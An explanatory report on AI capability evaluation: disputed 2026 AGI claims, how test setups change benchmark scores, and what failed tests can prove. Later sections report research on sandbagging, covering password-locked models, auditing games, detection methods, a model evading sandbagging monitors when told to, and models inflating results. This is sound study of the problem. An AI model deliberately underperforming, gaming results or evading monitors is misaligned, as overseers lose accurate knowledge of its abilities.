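Executives have been less careful with the term. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought we had achieved AGI. Fridman had defined it as AI that could essentially do Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang had in mind something like an app that succeeds instantly and then fades, and pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever". Although he thought AI met the definition, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

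Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. On 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He told them that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), but also said he personally thought "we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials made no such claim. Days earlier, Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", Hindustan Times noted.

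Huang then declared, for the second time that year, that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observed that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Gary Marcus called Huang's statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", and judged that Astra met only one or two of his own ten criteria for AGI. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, the same as its predecessor. ARC Prize, whose games had produced Astra's most impressive score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

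Astra does not clearly meet even the description Brockman gave in the spring. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business processes. That is a lot of computer work, but not almost all of it.

Both men have something to sell. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies buy, and Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term that OpenAI may as well use. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask them for evidence. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with no product to promote, and they criticise industry leaders for letting profitability shape the standard.

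### What people disagree about

In early 2026, Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AGI had not arrived. He listed things at which AI was still worse than almost all humans, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Chen and colleagues could accept every item on the list, because they don't require a system to be good at everything, so this part of the dispute is about definitions. They compare AI with an individual person, while Todd follows definitions that compare it with skilled people at most tasks, or that require all the main human abilities, a standard on which GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

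The choice of word still has consequences. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here and see that life has hardly changed, they will conclude that AGI doesn't matter much and be unprepared for much more powerful systems. Chen and colleagues worry about people who refuse to recognize that AGI is already here. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is evidence of what the models can do.

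Other disagreements are about facts and would remain even if people stopped using the word. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges often leave their real reasons, such as views about social policy, out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the text that models learn from. Another participant wondered whether this shows a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. Either way, researchers could test Leiter's claim by giving models new cases and comparing their decisions with those of real judges.

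One experiment could change Todd's view or that of Chen and colleagues, depending on the result. Suppose an employer gave an AI system an ordinary office job for six months, with good tools and the same help that a new employee gets. If it learned the job and dealt sensibly with whatever came up, and other systems did the same in many different jobs, Todd would have to give up much of his list. If the systems kept failing in ways that almost no new employee would, Chen and colleagues would struggle to maintain that current models have competent practical reasoning, which they count as part of the expert tier. Neither result would persuade Feser, because his objection is to what computers are, or Vannacci, because no behaviour could meet his condition.

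Whether AGI could have arrived unnoticed also depends partly on whether people disagree about words or facts. In January 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan declared in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that AGI was here and that "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know". If the remaining disagreement is about words, there may be no exact date to know. People saw each new ability as it appeared but never agreed on how many were enough to count as general intelligence.

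But a wrong idea of what AI is like can hide a real ability, because it affects what people ask AI to do. Someone who was sure language models could not produce an original proof had no reason to ask for one. Most of the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a shy teenager had asked it about its day, so they could not have found out whether it knew calculus.

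## One model, two scores: abilities a test setup can hide

Even the right task can fail to reveal a model's ability if the software around the model interferes. Testers may discover this only when someone runs the same model in another setup. In 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with unexplained rules.

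### What each setup lets the model remember

The two setups differ in what information they carry over from one move to the next. A model's parameters don't change during a game, so its only record of earlier moves is the text the software gives it. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup threw this reasoning away after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also began to drop the oldest moves.

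That limit leaves room in the record for at most 42 pictures of the game, because each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves. A model that played it as efficiently as a person would have lost access to its first moves before it finished.

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had completed Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on simple puzzle games. It switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

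The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 per cent with its earlier 7.8 per cent, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold, but only the 7.8 per cent was scored on the hidden games. The headline's claim has the same flaw, since Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent was also scored on the hidden games.

ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games in both setups. It calls the setup that keeps more context the "provider adapter". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figures for the two GPT-6.2 models.

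| Model | Games | Standard setup | With more context kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | hidden | 62.7% for $26,100 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | hidden | 70.3% for $24,200 | 100% for $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | hidden | 54.9% for $5,500 | 98.2% for $1,500 |

The higher-scoring run also cost less each time, because a model that keeps its plan doesn't have to work it out again. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on games Astra solved in both setups, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Sol's better run cost about $27 a game, not much more than the $15 to $20 ARC Prize spent on its human testers.

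ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned. In the standard setup, ARC Prize lists its score as 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored over 98 per cent at both levels. Astra therefore probably used much of the extra reasoning in the standard setup to recover what it had already worked out.

One result doesn't quite fit. TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning was set to "none", which would leave it no private reasoning to keep. Perhaps Astra needs only a good record of past moves, or perhaps it reasons in its visible replies. The published scores don't separate the effects of the two settings.

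### Whose ability does the higher score measure?

OpenAI answers that every score depends partly on the setup, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point. This is true, but it doesn't establish which setups are fair. ARC Prize has published software that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people made, so any model could get a perfect score with it.

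François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder, he accepts general-purpose settings that every user of a company's API (the interface through which programmers use a model) can turn on. Companies offer different settings, so comparisons between their models may be slightly uneven. Chollet accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

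This was a change from the spring, when ARC Prize planned to publish official scores obtained without any special setup, reasoning that a future AGI would not need task-specific help. Its current policy allows both kinds of result, labeled separately, because they "answer different evaluation questions".

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why Chollet draws a line. ARC Prize hired researchers to build setups around three public games, then tried the setups on the other public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with one of the hand-made setups. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the setup. So the model could read the grid and make valid moves, but it needed people to supply a strategy, and their strategy did not suit every game.

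*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as success on familiar games that fails to carry over to unfamiliar ones. But TR87 is not among the three games that the paper names as the basis for the setups, so the hand-made setup may have carried over to one new game and failed on another. Either way, the 97.1 per cent score is a poor guide to how Opus 4.6 would do on a new game.

The adapter is different because it contains no advice about any game. It summarizes Astra's earlier moves and reasoning, so it can include only what Astra has seen or worked out. It also raised Astra's score on games that neither Astra nor the adapter's makers should have seen. Human testers, too, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The higher score therefore seems the better measure of how well Astra learns a new game. The standard score partly measures how well Astra takes notes, which are its only way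 to make up for losing its earlier reasoning.

TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while the product on sale is a model. But it acknowledges that any developer can use the same features, so customers can have the system too. Its complaint about comparisons is stronger. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, when Astra's comparable score was 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's results page makes this mistake easy to make, because it lists 7.78 and 99.95 per cent in the same column without naming the setup. The page also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, presumably with an adapter, since it scored 79 per cent in the standard setup.

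Other setups are harder to classify. TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which Opus 5 cleared every level, but does not say how much Nvidia tailored it to the games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on the public games when software revised the setup automatically. In one version, the software could change only the agent's memory, while in another it could also change the agent's tools and skills. If a system discovers a useful strategy this way, we have less reason to credit a human designer, though the resources used in the search should count as part of those used to play.

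Trying many setups is also risky because some will score higher by luck. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". TNW cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. One, a score for Sol, had doubled because it came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. But luck can't explain much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter, Astra scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at four reasoning levels from medium to maximum, so choosing the best run added a point or so, while changing the setup added at least 36 points.

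### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from a much simpler change. They added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without changing the model, and its score on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from about 18 to 79 per cent.

This works for much the same reason as keeping the reasoning between moves. Suppose a problem requires multiplying 14 by 3 and then adding 6. If the model has to answer at once, it must do both steps before it produces its first token. If it writes "14 × 3 = 42" first, the 42 becomes part of the text it is processing, and it only has to add 6.

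Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that people outside OpenAI used with GPT-3. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that OpenAI later developed the idea internally and built it into its o1 model. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas about setups to keep moving into models. If so, part of what looks like a new ability in a model may be an old ability that no longer needs a special prompt.

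### How large the gap can be

There is no single figure for the elicitation gap, the amount by which better elicitation would raise a score. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, cite 2024 work by METR, which found that changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version on certain agentic tasks. But some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from METR's efforts in that period. They think METR gained less from its hard work on improving its own setups than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models.

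Both can be right, because the size of the gap depends on what the test setup lacks. A player without memory does very badly in a game that consists of discovering and remembering rules. A coding agent that can already run commands on a computer has most of what it needs, so more elaborate software may add only a few points.

Several small losses can also add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine features of a test, such as the tools, the reasoning setting and the version of the model. If a weak choice on each feature cut the score by 5 per cent, and the effects were independent, the model would keep 63 per cent of its score (0.95⁹). If each cut it by 10 per cent, the model would keep 39 per cent.

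They also give an example using factors from public results and interpolation, which leaves only about 12 per cent of the best system's capability. This figure does not measure one model's elicitation gap, because four of the factors come from comparisons in which both the model and the setup changed, and because in practice a strength in one place can make up for a weakness in another.

### Studies of old models that report on "AI"

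*Frontier Lag* mainly examines academic research on what language models can do in fields such as medicine, law and education. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated them. They placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared each with the best model publicly available when the study tested it.

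The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Some researchers used an older model, and some used a small, cheap model when a stronger one from the same family was available.

Readers often can't tell which model and setup produced a result. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2 per cent of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. In their hypothetical example, GPT-4o mini, with no tools or web search, does badly at diagnosing patients. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", and a doctor reasonably believes it.

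The 10.45-point figure is somewhat uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the full papers state when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. If they guessed too late, they would have compared the model with models that did not exist when it was tested. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature could be higher.

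Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the studies. A better model in a better setup might have failed in the same way, and they accept that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Still, they found a common way for an ability to go unnoticed. A model that can do the task is already on sale, but the published evidence is about a different one.

### How much is still hidden?

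One view is that models have many abilities that tests haven't revealed. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Better prompts, tools, longer reasoning and better memory each revealed more, and there is no obvious reason for the discoveries to stop. Companies also put more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one. People who hold this view don't mind that nobody can name a hidden ability, since hardly anyone in 2021 could have named step-by-step reasoning. They worry that by the time a test shows a model approaching a safety limit, the model may already have passed it.

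The opposing argument is that modern training already brings out most of a model's abilities. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a huge number of tasks and a program reinforces whatever succeeds. If the model could use its abilities much better on these tasks with the same amount of computation, it would probably have learned to do so during training. Hidden abilities should therefore be small on the kinds of task used in training and lie mainly in work that is hard to check.

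On this view, evaluators can put a rough limit even on that part. If a model can finish ten-hour programming tasks but only one-hour messy office tasks, a cautious evaluator can assume that a better setup would let it finish ten-hour office tasks too. This estimate may be far too high, but it is useful for planning because it is unlikely to be much too low.

ARC-AGI-3 supports this argument about what developers can get from their models, even though its games give exact feedback and two settings still tripled Sol's score. OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarised. The training had presumably drawn the ability out, and the official test then removed the conditions under which the model had learned to use it. OpenAI adds that other public benchmarks have surprised it in the same way. The case also shows that outsiders can badly underestimate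 a model without the developer hiding anything.

The argument has other limits. It depends on the assumption that models aren't much better at any important skill than at the tasks they trained on. It also covers only the amount of computation used in training. Someone willing to spend far more on each attempt might get further, although the extra cost could make this impractical. The argument is less reassuring if a model might hold back on purpose, because its results on the trained tasks might then understate its ability too.

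It is also unclear how much of the failure at messy work comes from poor elicitation. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in 2025, the company blamed many of Claude's mistakes on missing instructions and tools. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to do open-ended research had tools, money and repeated criticism, and left much of their budget unspent. Failure at a particular job could come from the setup or from the model's limits, and the only way to find out is to improve the setup and try again.

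### Measuring the remainder

Researchers can directly measure what earlier tests missed by keeping an old model unchanged and retesting it with each new method. If a model scored 20 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2028 on equally difficult tasks, the 2026 test missed at least 30 percentage points. Open-weight models suit this best, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't withdraw it.

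Such a test would also separate the effect of better setups from that of better models, which existing results do only roughly. With its context kept, Sol reached 38.3 per cent in July, and Astra was nearly perfect in a similar setup in September. They played different games, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the progress came from the model. Nvidia's result with Opus 5, another July model, suggests that much of it came from the setup. If Nvidia's setup contained no help specific to these games, Opus 5 already had the ability to finish them in July, and a score of 30.2 per cent did not reflect most of that ability.

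For current models, evaluators could give several teams the same model and increasing budgets for drawing out its abilities. If the teams worked separately, used different methods and all levelled off at about the same score, it would be less likely that much ability remained hidden. Evaluators could also train the model a little further. A hundred examples are too few to teach law, so if they raised a model's score on legal work from 10 to 80 per cent, the model probably had most of the skill already. Training a weaker model on the same examples would help to check this, because its score should rise much less.

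None of these tests can rule out that a method nobody has thought of would reveal more ability, but they would give numbers for particular kinds of work in place of a general argument about hidden ability. They would be most useful for work that needs human judges because no program can mark the answers. For example, researchers could give Claude Opus 4.8 new research questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used, in the best setup available in 2027, and ask expert reviewers to judge the papers without knowing which setup produced them.

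## Can a test show that an ability is absent? Null results and deliberate underperformance

If Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two more bad papers in the best setup of 2027, that would be further evidence that it cannot write a good one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model would be to fail both times even if it could write a good paper. The simplest case is a model that tries as hard as it can and fails every time.

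### What a hundred failures rule out

If every attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To put a limit on *p* with the usual 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator finds the value at which that many failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 100 attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 3 per cent.

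A null result can miss a rare ability. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all of 100 attempts about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

For many purposes such a rare success hardly counts as an ability, and Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success. Reliable abilities are much easier to rule out. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures are strong evidence that it has no reliable ability in that setup. But rare successes are valuable when a program can recognise them. For example, someone can run a model 3,000 times and use Lean to find the one valid proof.

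Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a run of failures should change an evaluator's mind. The rare event in that paper is a harmful answer, but the arithmetic is the same for a rare success. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, and the model then fails all 520 questions on a test. That result is nearly 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so the evaluator should now be about 93 per cent confident in the lower rate. If the two rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result would be only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one, and the evaluator's confidence would rise to just 56 per cent.

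Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed list of questions, the strongest possible evidence of absence is failure on all of them, so the length of the list sets the ceiling, and combining the results differently cannot raise it. Even 100,000 questions could not shift the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. The largest of the eight safety benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

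Benchmarks often provide less information than their number of questions suggests, because the questions aren't independent. Many are variations on shared templates, and a model that fails one variation tends to fail the others. If each template has ten questions, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a test of 520 questions provides about as much information as 274 independent ones.

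### Lower bounds and upper bounds

More attempts in one setup can't show what the model would do in another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

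GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaws when researchers first tested it. With better software around it, the same model managed 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try repeatedly. A model can also learn from the text it is processing, so it might narrowly fail at every part of a task in testing, then learn what it lacks while doing the real task.

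The example is a good reason to distrust a first failure. But Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that a failure to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems too sweeping, because the strength of the evidence depends on who was looking and how. Kaur gives an invented case in which a team of skilled testers, adjusting their approach as they go, would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a model with the property they are looking for and 10 per cent of the time against one without it. If the team fails, the odds shift ninefold towards absence. A fixed list of questions aimed at an event with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 entries to do as much. (The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it used, because each prompt depended on the answers before it.)

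Two failed campaigns would shift the odds 81-fold if they failed for unrelated reasons, but different teams often use the same methods and so miss the same things. If there is a one in 20 chance that no existing method would reveal an ability that is present, then no number of failed campaigns with those methods can shift the odds more than twentyfold. Someone who began with even odds could never get the probability of a hidden ability below about 5 per cent.

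Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing a test cannot guarantee that a model lacks an ability. They are writing about catastrophic risks, for which a 5 per cent chance is alarming. Someone who only wants to know whether today's models probably have a certain ability can still learn a lot from a result that lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 5.

An evaluator can't assume that a campaign would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often the campaign worked on them.

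### Password-locked models

A positive control is a fair comparison only if both models try equally hard. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, a term from sport for playing below one's real level to gain an advantage later. If a model underperformed whenever it recognised a test, a thousand failures would be little more evidence of a missing ability than one, because the same policy would have produced them all.

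Models could come to do this in several ways. A developer might train a model to look weak to inspectors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that it could also happen by mistake, for instance if a developer tried to remove a dangerous ability and only suppressed it. A model might also have learned goals that a high score would threaten, and underperform to protect them. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot tell whether they have recovered a hidden ability unless they already know it is there.

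Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by training models to hide abilities. The models were trained to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. The score with the password showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to get the same performance without the password.

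A little further training usually restored most of the hidden performance. One good example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this kind of spillover occurred even when different areas had different passwords.

When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples, they let the model attempt problems and reinforced the correct answers. This often worked too, but only if the locked model already got some answers right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the subject, so it gave too few correct answers to reinforce.

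Barnett and Thiergart see a deeper problem, which is that nobody can write the examples for an ability that no person has. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper, tests a partial answer. The researchers trained models to hold back on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, then retrained them with only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, its examples alone restored nearly full performance. When it was much weaker, the researchers also had to reinforce good answers afterwards. Reinforcement alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the supervisor's marking.

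The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from later use. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* adds that the tasks were short and that the artificial sandbagging may have been more superficial than any a model would develop by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar point about their passwords. In a toy experiment with small models that had been locked from the start of training, recovery still worked but took two to four times as many examples.

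### Four models told to give wrong answers

Researchers have recently looked for traces of underperformance inside the model. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in November, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A large model has thousands of these heads.

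Researchers gave each of four models the same 400 exam questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they drew a network linking pairs of attention heads whose activity varied together, keeping the strongest quarter of the links. They used four methods to find groups of heads with many links among them. When a model underperformed, heads had fewer links within their own groups. This happened in all four models and with all four methods.

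Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered the models' accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when they were answering honestly. They got much larger gains by training small adjustments to the same heads on a few correct examples. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, while the models were still instructed to underperform.

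| Model | No intervention | Five worked examples in the prompt | Light retraining of the whole model | Retraining the selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

Including worked examples in the prompt was the best of these methods for Qwen but made Mistral worse. An evaluator who had tried only that method on Mistral would have badly underestimated it. Retraining the selected heads was more dependable, with results on Qwen varying by about one percentage point between runs, compared with about 11 for light retraining.

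The results were more mixed on models with an ability locked by training. For two password-locked versions of Mistral, light retraining reached only 39 and 21 per cent. Retraining the selected heads reached 52 per cent on both, and putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58 and 51 per cent. With another kind of lock, full retraining did slightly better than the new method on one version of Mistral and worse on the other. A few good examples therefore do not always unlock an ability, although the 2024 results might suggest that they do.

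The method also starts by comparing a model's honest and dishonest behaviour. Researchers who prompt a model to behave each way know which is which because they wrote the instructions. An evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming doesn't know which of its behaviour is honest, and if the model holds back under both instructions, the comparison may miss the heads that matter.

Other techniques also give uneven results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes adding random noise to a model's parameters. As the noise increases, an ordinary model gets steadily worse, while a sandbagging model often improves at first, presumably because the noise disrupts the suppression before it damages the ability. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, noise raised Llama's score from 16.5 to 40.7 per cent but slightly lowered that of GPT-OSS. *Reference-Grafting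 Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity to match a reference from honest answers. Across five models told to underperform, this method recovered between 24 and 100 per cent of the missing performance.

### Catching a sandbagger is harder than unlocking one

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, used a game to test whether deliberate underperformance can be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose on certain tests, and the other team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two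 correctly, one fewer than if it had labelled every model normal.

Yet training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious problem for someone investigating deception, but less so for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because if one example raises the score, the higher score is the better estimate either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test's own kind of task as a precaution, without first trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Ten models and one team of investigators are also too few to estimate a detection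 rate.

### Scores too low for guessing

When psychologists who assess memory loss or brain injury suspect a patient of faking, they can check with a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four choices each, someone who knows nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so a patient who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

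In April, Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested three small language models for below-chance scores. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10 per cent. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under several instructions, including one to underperform deliberately. Cacioli had preregistered the prediction that at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject would fall significantly below chance. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent.

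Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, gave mostly the same answers as before despite the instruction. Llama-3-8B did worse because it favoured options in the middle of the list, choosing E or F 58 per cent of the time whatever the question. In physics, this made it 33 points more accurate on questions whose correct answer was E.

At least two of the models could have done what the test is designed to detect. When Cacioli told them to choose the option *least* likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell to 2.4 per cent in economics and Phi's to 3 per cent. They evidently knew enough to avoid the right answer, but they didn't do so when told to "deliberately underperform". A person who wants to appear forgetful usually has to think about each question, whereas a model can satisfy a vague request to do badly without considering the answers.

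Larger models given a more specific instruction do sometimes score below chance. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.3-70B without any intervention scored 16.5 per cent on MMLU and 6.5 per cent on a set of science questions, while guessing would give about 25 per cent on each. Some of its answers may have been unusable rather than wrong. But the prompt gave the model a reason to choose wrong answers, so it was closer to Cacioli's "least likely" instruction than to a general request to do badly.

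Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake, so their absence doesn't show that a model tried. The method also works only on tests where the expected score from guessing is known. Research papers and week-long programming tasks have no such score, and a poor result on either looks much the same whether or not the model tried.

### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document the company published with the model, reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests when instructed to, without being caught even by monitors built to detect such sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that it told the model to evade the monitors.

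Other evidence concerns what models do unprompted. In July, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use had found no instances of sandbagging. It said the same of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later in the year.

These are also null results, so the rule of three applies with one change. If a monitor would detect only a fraction *d* of real cases, finding none in *n* independent answers puts the rate below about 3/(n × d). With a million answers and a monitor that detects one case in ten, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Even that low rate may not be reassuring, because sandbagging would more likely be concentrated in the small share of answers that belong to important tests than spread evenly over a model's work. OpenAI's experiment also served as a positive control, which its monitors failed. This does not refute Anthropic's finding, since Anthropic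 has different models and monitors, but it shows why such a finding should be reported with a detection rate.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41 to 51 per cent of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves in general.

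There is some evidence that models can underperform without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 work in which models did so in controlled settings, and *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports one such case in an unmodified model. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents and then told it that scoring too well on a test would lead to further training that removed some of its abilities. They conclude that a model might hold back in such a situation, but do not claim that any model is doing so on a real test. Their scenario also gave the model an unusually clear reason to do badly.

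Most of the dishonesty that evaluators have caught involves models inflating their results. In Epoch's test of inventing a training method, for example, the models made their results look better than they were. This is to be expected when training rewards high scores. It makes widespread sandbagging less likely at present, though a model with a habit of gaming tests might also learn to score low deliberately if low scores were rewarded.

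### Hiding an ability everywhere, or only in tests

A model that was hiding general intelligence altogether would have to do so in nearly every conversation, because people ask models to do almost everything that a test of general intelligence would include. Each conversation usually begins without any memory of the others, so thousands of copies would have to decide separately to underperform, and each would have to judge how well a weaker model would do. One careless success in a saved transcript could reveal the ability. The model would also have had to underperform during training, when developers reinforce whatever succeeds, and to keep doing so when they retrained it on new examples. Outsiders can also retrain open-weight models.

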